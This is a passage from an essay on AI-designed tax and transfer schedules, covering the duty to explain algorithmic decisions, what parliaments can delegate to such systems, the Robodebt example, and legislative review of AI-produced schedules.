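Deleting a rule about rent subsidies can take money from poor tenants, so this tool came close to benefit design. But it judged whether a statute required each rule, and the Emirates' plan concerned drafting and amending laws. Neither involved an AI system deciding how much a dollar to one person should count relative to a dollar to another.

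### The duty to explain

The philosopher John Danaher warned in 2016 of "algocracy", government by algorithms that citizens cannot understand or take part in. Seth Lazar has argued that officials who use opaque systems owe an explanation to the whole political community, as well as the person affected, because the community has to judge whether the officials are using their power properly. Since 2016, French law has required public bodies to tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them and to explain its main rules on request.

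A tax office can easily explain a bill under an AI-designed schedule from the published rates, but the rates are harder to explain. Zheng and colleagues write that their simulated economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules the planner learned, and suggest that simpler schedules may achieve less welfare.

Using Saez's calculation, a government could publish the gains and losses from one more point of tax in each bracket. Citizens could check these sums without understanding the neural network that found the schedule, but the sums would cover only small changes in tax rates.

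### What can be delegated

Once someone with authority has set the weights, it seems natural to leave the rest to the AI system. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) formalizes this idea with a theorem from social choice theory, under which any ranking of outcomes that meets certain conditions must follow a single welfare function. The AI system can then use its own judgment only to break ties between outcomes that the function scores equally.

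Many countries separate the goals of monetary policy from the means of achieving them. The British government sets an inflation target, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it expects will meet that target. Similarly, an AI tax designer could predict how people will respond to a reform, search for tax and transfer schedules, check them for Pareto efficiency and draft the rules. Parliament would still decide whose welfare counts, how to measure it and which rights to protect.

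The division is less clear for taxes, because technical estimates can matter more than the weights. Under the assumptions of the earlier table of top rates, the best top rate rises by only one point if parliament raises η from 1 to 2. If the system changes its estimate of the elasticity from 0.25 to 0.5, the rate falls by about 16 points. Whoever controls that estimate has more influence over the top rate than a parliament choosing between those two values of η. The estimate is also uncertain, so many schedules will have scores too close to tell apart, and the system will use its own judgment to choose among them.

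Carrying out a rule can also change it. Australian law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. From the mid-2010s, the government used an automated scheme, Robodebt, to spread people's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights, and demanded money back if the result didn't match what they had reported. A woman who earned 26,000 dollars in half a year and claimed benefits in the other half would appear to have earned 1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. The government conceded in 2019 that it had no legal basis for debts calculated this way. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, and nobody had voted to change who should get support.

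People also discover what they value by looking at particular policies. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials cannot rank their values before considering policies, because they learn how much they care about one goal only when they see how much of another they must give up for it. Tacchetti and colleagues note that the original *AI Economist* produced marginal rates above 50 percent at every income and up to 80 percent on low incomes, which they doubt voters would accept. A parliament that had approved the objective without foreseeing those rates might reject them without contradicting itself.

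A parliament that sets the weights should also vote on the tax and transfer schedule the system produces. It could limit how far the system may move any rate before the next vote, as the Social Environment Design framework does with a cap on changes to the rules. If members reject a schedule, they can change the weights, add a constraint or question the estimates. They should say which they are doing, because otherwise the published weights will no longer account for the taxes people pay.
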